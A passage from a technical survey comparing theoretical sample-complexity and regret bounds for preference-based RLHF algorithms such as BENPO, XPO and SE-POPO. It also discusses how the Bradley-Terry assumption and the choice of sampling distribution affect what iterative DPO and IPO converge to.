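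### Choosing the informative response

The other way to avoid the exponential factor is to search for the response instead of waiting for it to appear. Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), an algorithm by Nan and colleagues, does this without assuming diverse features. Like Ye and colleagues' algorithm, it combines a policy from a minimax oracle with an explorer. Ye and colleagues' explorer, called the enhancer, is an entire policy, while BENPO's searches for an informative response to each prompt separately.

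With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the duality gaps is of order

d · log(NT/δ) / β.

The sum of the equilibrium gaps is half as large. Nan and colleagues say this is the first bound for general preference functions that is logarithmic in T and not exponential in 1/β under a standard KL penalty.

The squared-error argument shows why such an explorer is enough. The gap is at most M²/(2β), where M is the largest prediction error for the current policy against any response. If the explorer picks the response with the largest uncertainty, the error against every other response is at most of that size, and the next comparison reduces that uncertainty. By the definition of the eluder coefficient, the squared uncertainties add up to at most about d, so the M² terms add up to at most about 2·d·ln(NT/δ). Dividing by 2β gives regret of at most about d·ln(NT/δ)/β. The bound has no exp(1/β) factor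 because the learner never relies on the reference policy to produce the response.

The next table shows the number of comparisons needed for an average gap of 0.05 with a million candidates, 95% confidence and an eluder coefficient of 10. The BENPO figures assume the constant from this short derivation, since the theorem doesn't specify one.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer, Ye and colleagues (20 rounds) | 59 million | 59 million | 59 million |
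| Greedy, constant as proved | 970 million | 5 × 10^47 | 10^403 |
| Greedy, tighter constant | 14,000 | 1.7 billion | 7 × 10^49 |
| BENPO, assumed constant | 5,100 | 55,000 | 600,000 |

BENPO needs few enough comparisons that collecting them is feasible, but it updates its policy after each one. At β = 0.1 that means 55,000 calls to the minimax oracle, while the enhancer algorithm makes 20. The explorer must also search over all possible responses, which is only feasible approximately for a language model. In their language-model experiments, Nan and colleagues did not run BENPO but used a simplified version of a different algorithm, which works without a minimax oracle.

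*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives another result. According to Nan and colleagues, it also avoids the exponential factor but requires linear function approximation. Lee and colleagues add that the linear model uses features of pairs of responses, whereas in practice developers usually have features only for single responses.

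| Algorithm | Main assumption | Oracles and other tools | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer, Ye and colleagues | Realizability | Minimax oracle, search over policies | √T, with no factor that depends on β |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Realizability | Minimax oracle | exp(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ) |
| Greedy, Lee and colleagues | Bilinear model, diverse features | Minimax oracle, exploration policy | D⁴(log T)²/(β·C_min), or √T |
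| Explore-then-commit, Lee and colleagues | Low-rank bilinear model, diverse features | One oracle call, exploration policy | √(rT/β)/C_min², or T^(2/3) |
| Nayak and colleagues | Linear payoffs in features of pairs | Minimax oracle | log T, not exponential in 1/β |
| BENPO, Nan and colleagues | Realizability | Minimax oracle, search over responses | d·log(NT/δ)/β |

(The √T for the enhancer is the regret that Wu and colleagues infer from its sample bound.)

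The papers disagree about one entry, the bound of Lee and colleagues. It is linear in 1/β in their theorem, but Nan and colleagues write that it still contains exp(1/β). An exponential could, however, enter through C_min. If the exploration policy were the reference policy, and only a response with probability exp(−0.25/β) revealed some feature direction, then C_min would be about as small as that probability. The assumption of diverse features rules out this case.

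### How much further the bounds could fall

All the results in the table are upper bounds. A game with two responses shows that the factor (log T)/β is unavoidable. Only comparisons of A with B are informative, so after n rounds any learner has seen at most n useful answers. By the van Trees inequality, a standard limit on estimation, the squared error in the estimated win rate is then at least about 1/(4n), averaged over a range of possible win rates near one half. The gap is about the squared error divided by 8β. Adding up 1/(32βn) over the rounds gives regret of at least about

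ln T / (32β),

once T is well above 1/β². This holds for every algorithm, however much computation it uses.

If there are d equally common prompts with unrelated preferences, each gets 1/d of the comparisons, and the regret is about d times as large. The BENPO bound therefore has the right dependence on β and T, but it has an extra factor of log N. For d unrelated prompts with 100 possible win rates each, ln N is about 4.6d, so the upper bound grows as d² while the lower bound grows as d.

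With d = 10 and β = 0.1, a gap of 0.001 takes at least about 3,100 comparisons by this calculation, while the BENPO bound with the assumed constant gives 3.2 million.

Logarithmic regret is also possible without a penalty. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) gives an algorithm that achieves it in games with two options per player and noisy payoffs. This doesn't contradict the √T lower bound. In the dueling-bandit result of Yue and colleagues, for example, regret with two options is of order (ln T)/m, where m is the margin by which one option beats the other. This is logarithmic in T for any fixed m but grows without limit as m shrinks. A penalty replaces 1/m with 1/β, so a single logarithmic bound covers all preferences, including near-ties.

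### Back to 1/ε² for plain win rates

As shown earlier, a penalised gap of at most ε guarantees a plain win rate of only 1/2 − ε − β·KL(π′, ref) against a rival π′. To keep the last term below ε for every rival within KL divergence K of the reference policy, β must be at most ε/K. A sample bound of order 1/(βε) then becomes

1/(βε) = K/ε².

The fast rate has disappeared. The table shows β and the resulting factor 1/(βε), which multiplies the eluder coefficient and the logarithms.

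| Rival's KL, K | β for ε = 0.05 | Factor | β for ε = 0.01 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.02 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 40,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |

An ordinary bound of order 1/ε² has a factor of 400 at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01, whatever K is. The fast bound is therefore better only against rivals with K below 1. One such rival draws four responses from the reference policy and keeps the best, which gives a KL divergence of at most about 0.64. For a rival that always gives one particular long response, the KL divergence is 100 or more, so the fast bound is at least a hundred times worse. The bound for greedy sampling is far worse still, because its factor of exp(1/β) becomes exp(K/ε), which is exp(200) for K = 10 and ε = 0.05.

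No choice of β can avoid this, because the 1/ε² lower bound on comparisons applies to any algorithm that finds an unpenalised equilibrium, including one that uses a penalty.

The same trade-off appears in work on learning games from noisy payoffs. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) adds a penalty to a game and proves that the penalised equilibrium is an equilibrium of the original game to within an amount proportional to the penalty's weight. For a learner near the penalised equilibrium, the duality gap in the original game is at most of the order of the penalty's weight plus the square root of the learner's KL divergence from that equilibrium, and this square root cancels the gain from squaring the error.

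The fast rate is useful when the goal is the penalised equilibrium itself. β is then fixed, and reaching a gap well below β takes comparatively few samples. At β = 0.1, the factor for ε = 0.001 is 10,000 instead of a million.

The fast rate helps only in a narrow range under the weak penalties that some developers use for language models. Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with β between 0.000625 and 0.0025. Ignoring constants, the fast rate then helps only for gaps below 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one win rate that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 295,000 comparisons.

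## What the Bradley-Terry assumption changes in the guarantees

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learner can look for the policy with the highest reward without considering competing policies. The assumption simplifies the problem but can change which policy counts as best.

### Two targets

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption and without a KL penalty, maximizing reward and finding a Nash equilibrium lead to the same policies. The response with the highest reward beats every other response at least half the time, so a policy that always gives it is a von Neumann winner. A policy that sometimes gives a lower-reward response loses more than half its comparisons against that policy, so it can't be an equilibrium.

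With a penalty, the targets differ. Reward-based RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and its optimum is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

The equilibrium of the preference game has the same form, with the win rate against the equilibrium policy in place of r(a). Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 2, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.5. Reward-based RLHF gives the better response with probability σ(2/0.5) ≈ 0.98. In the preference game, the better response beats the other 88% of the time, so its win rate against the equilibrium policy is 0.38 higher than the other's, and the equilibrium policy gives it with probability σ(0.38/0.5) ≈ 0.68.

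| Reward difference | Reward-based, β = 0.5 | Game, β = 0.5 | Game, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 73% | 98% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 73% | 98% |

For small reward differences, the logistic function has a slope of about 1/4, so the game at β behaves like reward-based training at 4β. The last column corrects for this, but the correction fails for large differences because a win rate can't exceed one. Under both targets, a response with a higher reward still gains more relative to the reference policy.

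The targets coincide again if the payoff is the log-odds of winning. Ye and colleagues point out that this payoff equals r(a) − r(b) under Bradley-Terry. The first player's score is then its own average reward, adjusted for the penalty, minus the same quantity for the opponent, so the opponent's choice no longer affects the best reply and both players choose the reward-based optimum. Ye and colleagues kept the win rate mostly for historical reasons and think their analysis would carry over to log-odds with slight changes.

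Log-odds have their own drawbacks. They have no upper limit, so mistaking a preference probability of 99% for 99.9% produces as large an error as mistaking 50% for 91%. They also change the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. In the A, B, C cycle without a penalty, the equilibrium policy of the log-odds game chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and a policy that always answers B beats it 52.6% of the time.

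### The rate in T stays the same

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues published the first provably efficient algorithm for reward-based iterative RLHF with a KL penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons for rewards linear in d features, multiplied by exp(1/β) because it learns from comparisons. Like the enhancer algorithm, it takes the second response from a policy chosen for its uncertainty, and the number of comparisons grows with 1/ε² for both algorithms.

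Zhao and colleagues improve the rate with KL-UCB, which fits a reward function, raises the estimate for each response in proportion to its uncertainty, and uses the optimal penalised policy for the raised rewards. Its regret is at most of order d·ln(NT)/β for N candidate reward functions. But the theorem assumes the learner observes a noisy numerical score for each response rather than a comparison. Zhao and colleagues say the result extends readily to comparisons but don't prove it. BENPO achieves the same order from comparisons with general preferences, so the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't improve the dependence on T, d or β in these bounds.

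The Bradley-Terry assumption can't improve the dependence on T for the preference game either. The earlier lower bound of order (ln T)/β uses only two responses, as does the 1/ε² lower bound without a penalty, so both also hold under Bradley-Terry.

Wu and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, since they analyse greedy sampling under both assumptions. Online, the regret is of order exp(1/β)·d·ln(NT/δ) in both cases. Offline, the Bradley-Terry version needs

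n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C_ref · ln(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. The factor in front of C_ref·ln(N/δ)/ε is about 120 at β = 1 and 8 × 10^10 at β = 0.1. For general preferences it was 95,000 and 1.8 × 10^39, but the tighter argument given earlier reduces these factors to about 74 and 10^12. Most of the difference therefore comes from the proof, not from the assumption.

The Bradley-Terry theorem also limits rewards to between 0 and 1, so the best response can beat the worst at most 73% of the time. This is a severe restriction for questions with a right answer.

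### How XPO explores

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, give a method, XPO, that explores without searching for an enhancer. It adds one term to the loss of DPO, which relies on the fact that the reward-based optimum reveals the reward up to a constant:

β·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) = r(a) − V, where V = β·ln Σ π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

V is the highest penalised score any policy can reach under the reward r. Every candidate policy therefore corresponds to a reward function, so fitting the policy to comparisons also fits the reward.

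In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a comparison, and chooses the policy that minimises

α·Σ ln π(ã) − Σ ln σ(β·ln(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·ln(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

The right-hand sum is the DPO loss on all comparisons so far. The left-hand sum, over responses ã drawn from the reference policy, is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. By the formula for V, ln π(ã) is small when V is large compared with r(ã). So among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours the one whose reward function leaves the most room for improvement over the reference policy. Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle *optimism*. The policy scores well if the room for improvement is real; otherwise it produces the overrated responses, and comparisons of them correct the reward.

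Suppose the reference policy gives Z with probability exp(−0.5/β) and otherwise answers X. One candidate reward function scores Z 1 higher than X, and the other scores it 1 lower. As in the greedy sampling example, both fit the data equally well until Z appears. At β = 0.1, the first candidate's policy gives Z 99.3% of the time. Its ln π(X) is about −5, compared with almost 0 for the second candidate's policy, so the bonus selects the first candidate, and the next comparison is very likely Z against X.

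Online DPO has no bonus and may settle on the other candidate. It must then wait for a response that even the reference policy gives only about once in 150 draws at β = 0.1, or once in 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01. Xie and colleagues prove that such delays can occur for any β below about 0.087. In their two-response example, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best score by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01 that is 134,000 rounds. (Nan and colleagues prove a similar exponential lower bound for INPO in the preference game.)

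The proof for XPO splits the current policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is how much the policy's reward function underestimates the possible improvement over the reference policy, and the bonus keeps this underestimate small. The second is the reward function's prediction error on pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. This error shrinks as data accumulate because XPO collects such pairs.

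Let R be the range of the rewards, and suppose every candidate policy's log-probabilities stay within about R/β of the reference policy's. Up to logarithmic factors, XPO then needs on the order of

R² · exp(4R) · C_cov · ln(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate policies. C_cov, the *coverability*, measures how well the best possible single distribution could cover all the candidate policies. In the example with X and Z it is at most 2, because an even mixture of X and Z covers everything. Coverage by the reference policy is about 150 at β = 0.1 and grows exponentially in 1/β. XPO thus avoids an exp(1/β) factor and doesn't need a minimax oracle. Its loss is not convex, though, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls.

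### Why the argument fails in a preference game

For the regularized equilibrium, the formula behind DPO becomes

β·ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) = P(a beats π*) − constant.

Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, a response's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces its reward. A reward is the same in every round, but this win rate depends on the policy the learner is trying to find. Comparisons against early opponents may therefore be little help in predicting how a response would do against the equilibrium policy.

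Optimism about the best achievable score is also useless in a preference game. XPO favors the candidate with the most room for improvement, but every such game has a value of one half, so comparing values cannot rank candidate preference functions.

Nan and colleagues add that exploration in a game must cover possible opponents as well as good responses. In the X, Y, Z game, a learner that always answers X needs to compare X with Z, but only because Z might beat X. Z is not the best response in either world, since it loses to X in World 1 and to Y in World 2. Searching for responses with potentially high rewards therefore gives no reason to try Z.

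Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), an algorithm by Nan and colleagues, therefore separates stabilisation from exploration. It has a term that resembles XPO's bonus but raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, which stabilises the update. A separate policy explores by searching for opponents that the comparisons cover poorly.

### The exponential cost of large reward differences

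The factor exp(4R) in XPO's bound reflects a weakness of comparisons under Bradley-Terry. When one response is much better than the other, it wins almost every time, so the outcome gives little information about how much better it is. If the better response wins with probability p, the standard error of the estimated reward difference after n comparisons is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce this error to 0.5.

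| Reward difference | Win rate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

The choice of opponent therefore strongly affects how many comparisons are needed. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the reference policy's usual response has a reward of 0. The good responses beat it 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 111,000 comparisons for each response. If the two good responses are compared with each other instead, about 15 comparisons are enough to show which is better at the same threshold.

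XPO and greedy sampling both draw the second response from the reference policy, so their comparisons become uninformative once the current policy is good. Xie and colleagues call the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that every earlier guarantee contains it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that a learner can avoid it by improving the opponent as it goes. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, has four steps:

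1. Choose a *sampler*, a policy that supplies the second response in every comparison. At first this is the reference policy.
2. Run T rounds of training similar to XPO's, but with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler, not for a high predicted reward.
3. Replace the sampler with a random draw from the T policies just trained.
4. Repeat this about R times and return the last mixture.

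A poor sampler can't separate the best responses from one another, but it can still help the learner find responses better than the sampler's own. If the best policy beats the sampler almost every time and the learner comes within 0.1 of that win rate, the learner wins about 90% of its comparisons with the sampler. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that beats another 90% of the time has a reward about 2.2 higher. Each stage therefore improves the sampler by a roughly constant amount, and the number of comparisons needed doesn't grow exponentially with R.

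Once the learner's responses are better than the sampler's by at most 1 in reward, win rates are informative again. Chen and colleagues prove that a response's shortfall in reward is then at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. The total sample complexity is of order d·R⁷·ln(N/δ)/ε². R⁷ is about 78,000 at R = 5 and 10 million at R = 10, while exp(4R) is about 490 million and 2 × 10^17.

The theorem's guarantee is for the unpenalised reward and requires β to shrink as T grows, so the 1/ε rate is not available. The theorem also assumes that win rates are linear in d known features. Bradley-Terry win rates are a logistic function of the reward, so they may not be linear in a few features even when the reward is. Some of the exponential factor may therefore reappear in d, as it does in the eluder coefficient for linear rewards.

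The preference game avoids part of this problem because its error is measured in win rates. Without a penalty, the strongest rival under Bradley-Terry always gives the response with the highest reward. Since the logistic function is concave for positive differences, an equilibrium gap of g then limits the reward shortfall to

g · R/(σ(R) − 1/2),

or about 20g at R = 10. The regret bound of Saha and Krishnamurthy has no exponential factor, so for K responses it implies an order of K·R²·ln N/ε² comparisons. This is a better dependence on R than R⁷, but the factor K remains.

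Chen and colleagues also compared three methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained with each method for three rounds, using a reward model as the annotator. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 36.1% for iterative DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for SE-POPO. When the training annotator judged answers to new prompts, the three win rates were within one percentage point of each other (72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%). The version of SE-POPO they ran uses a simplified bonus, and its answers were slightly longer than those of iterative DPO.

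A separate test is more relevant to the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy, and again with one response from the reference policy. After two rounds, the win rates against the starting model were nearly equal (87.0% and 86.8%). After three, they were 91.2% and 89.4%. This fits the argument that comparisons with a weak opponent become less useful, although the difference is small. (The average rewards printed for the third round point the other way, but the paper's text and main table suggest that two entries are swapped.)

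Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses. SE-POPO compromises by keeping its sampler fixed during each stage and improving it between stages.

### The bounds side by side

The table omits logarithmic factors in T and 1/ε. Error is measured in reward for the Bradley-Terry rows and KL-UCB, and in win probability for the other rows.

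| Method | Preferences | Order of comparisons for error ε | Coverage or exploration | What it must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, online | Bradley-Terry, linear reward | exp(1/β)·d²/ε² | Uncertain second policy | Search over policies |
| XPO, online | Bradley-Terry | R²·exp(4R)·C_cov·ln N/ε² | Bonus in the loss | Minimum of a non-convex loss |
| SE-POPO, online | Bradley-Terry, linear win rates | d·R⁷·ln N/ε² | Bonus and improving sampler | Minimum of a non-convex loss |
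| KL-UCB, online | Scores, not comparisons | d·ln N/(βε) | Bonus on each reward | Uncertainty of each response |
| Greedy, online | Bradley-Terry | exp(1/β)·d·ln N/ε | Reference policy | Reward-based optimum |
| Greedy, online | General | exp(1/β)·d·ln N/ε | Reference policy | Minimax oracle |
| Enhancer, online | General | d²·ln N/ε² | Uncertain second policy | Minimax oracle, search over policies |
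| BENPO, online | General | d·ln N/(βε) | Uncertain second response | Minimax oracle, search over responses |
| Pessimism, offline | Bradley-Terry | 1/ε | Data cover the optimal policy | Worst plausible reward |
| Pessimism, offline | General | C·ln N/ε² | Data cover the equilibrium against every rival | Search over policies, rivals and preferences |

The Bradley-Terry assumption helps most in the last two rows. (Wu and colleagues cite other work from 2025 for the Bradley-Terry entry.) Suppose X is the best response and the data compare X with several other responses, but not with Z. A pessimistic learner gives Z the lowest plausible reward and chooses X, so the missing comparisons do no harm, although they can in a preference game.

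Bradley-Terry also excludes both worlds of the X, Y, Z game. X and Y tie in both worlds, so under Bradley-Terry they would have equal rewards and beat Z equally often. But in each world, one of them beats Z 70% of the time and the other never beats Z.

The Bradley-Terry assumption also makes computation easier. Once the learner has a reward function, the formula for the optimal policy gives the relative probability of any two responses, so the learner doesn't have to solve a game. If the features are fixed, a class of reward functions can be much smaller than a class of general preference functions, as the earlier parameter counts showed.

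### When the assumption is false

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the choice of responses to compare affects how quickly the learner finds the reward, but with unlimited data it doesn't affect which reward the learner finds. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, the choice also affects which reward the learner finds, even with unlimited data.

A fitted Bradley-Terry reward can fail to rank the von Neumann winner first even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose D beats E 55% of the time, D beats F 55%, and E beats F 95%. D beats both others, so it is the von Neumann winner. But if each response is equally common in the data, the average win rates are 53% for D, 63% for E and 33% for F, and the fitted reward ranks E first. D ranks first only if F makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. Iterative training can correct the error in this example, because the first update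 makes F rarer and a later batch may then put D first.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this effect for identity preference optimization (IPO) with known preferences. No single sampling distribution ranks the response that beats all others at the top for every set of preferences. But for each set, some distribution does, and the distributions used in the proof give more weight to preferred responses, as a partly trained model would. For some transitive preferences, no distribution produces the whole order correctly. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, every distribution produces the right order.

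Adding paraphrases has a similar effect. If F makes up a twentieth of the candidates in the example, D ranks first. If enough paraphrases of F are added to raise its share above a ninth, E ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

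Ge and colleagues also proved that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, even when the data contain every comparison, so the failure is not due to sampling. Because the parameters affect all responses at once, the best overall fit can get a unanimous preference wrong.

### Where repeated updates lead

For IPO, the policy after unlimited comparisons has a simple formula. If both responses in each pair come from a distribution μ, it is

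π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats μ)/β).

This is the penalized best reply to μ. If the developer keeps the reference policy fixed and always samples from the current policy, and the process converges, then μ equals π. The policy is then its own penalized best reply, which makes it the regularized Nash equilibrium.

A similar argument applies to iterative DPO, even though DPO assumes Bradley-Terry. The reward it fits reproduces each response's average win rate. When reward differences are small, this reward is about four times the win rate plus a constant, so if training converges, the policy is close to the regularized equilibrium with coefficient β/4. Iterative DPO can therefore avoid a bad policy even when Bradley-Terry is false, as long as it keeps training on comparisons of the policy's own responses.

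Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, iterative training may not converge. In a symmetric cycle where each response beats the next 60% of the time, with a uniform reference policy, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* implies that IPO moves away from equilibrium when β is below 0.058. It is guaranteed to converge from any starting point when β is above 0.087. The linear calculation behind the 0.058 threshold also implies that iterative DPO moves away from equilibrium when β is below about 0.23.

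If half of the sampled responses come from a fixed older policy, the threshold for IPO drops to 0.029. But this also generally changes which policy IPO converges to, because the final policy is then a best reply to a mixture of itself and the older one.

Resetting the reference policy weakens the KL penalty. Suppose each round's reference is a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight w, and the original reference policy. If the process converges, the effective KL coefficient at the limit is β(1 − w), so β = 0.1 and w = 0.9 give an effective coefficient of 0.01.

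At w = 1, nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. If preferences have a strict, strongly transitive order, as under Bradley-Terry with distinct rewards, the policy then converges to always giving the top response. This is the correct target without a penalty, but it defeats the purpose of the penalty if the developer wanted to keep some variety.

The paper also simulates these updates on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt. On the 118 cyclic examples, oscillation was stronger on average with a smaller β, more sampling from the current policy, or a larger w. On the 4,924 strongly transitive examples, the same changes made the final policy more concentrated. The cycles are partly artificial because the simulation picks a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses. These counts are therefore not evidence of how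 often human preferences are cyclic.
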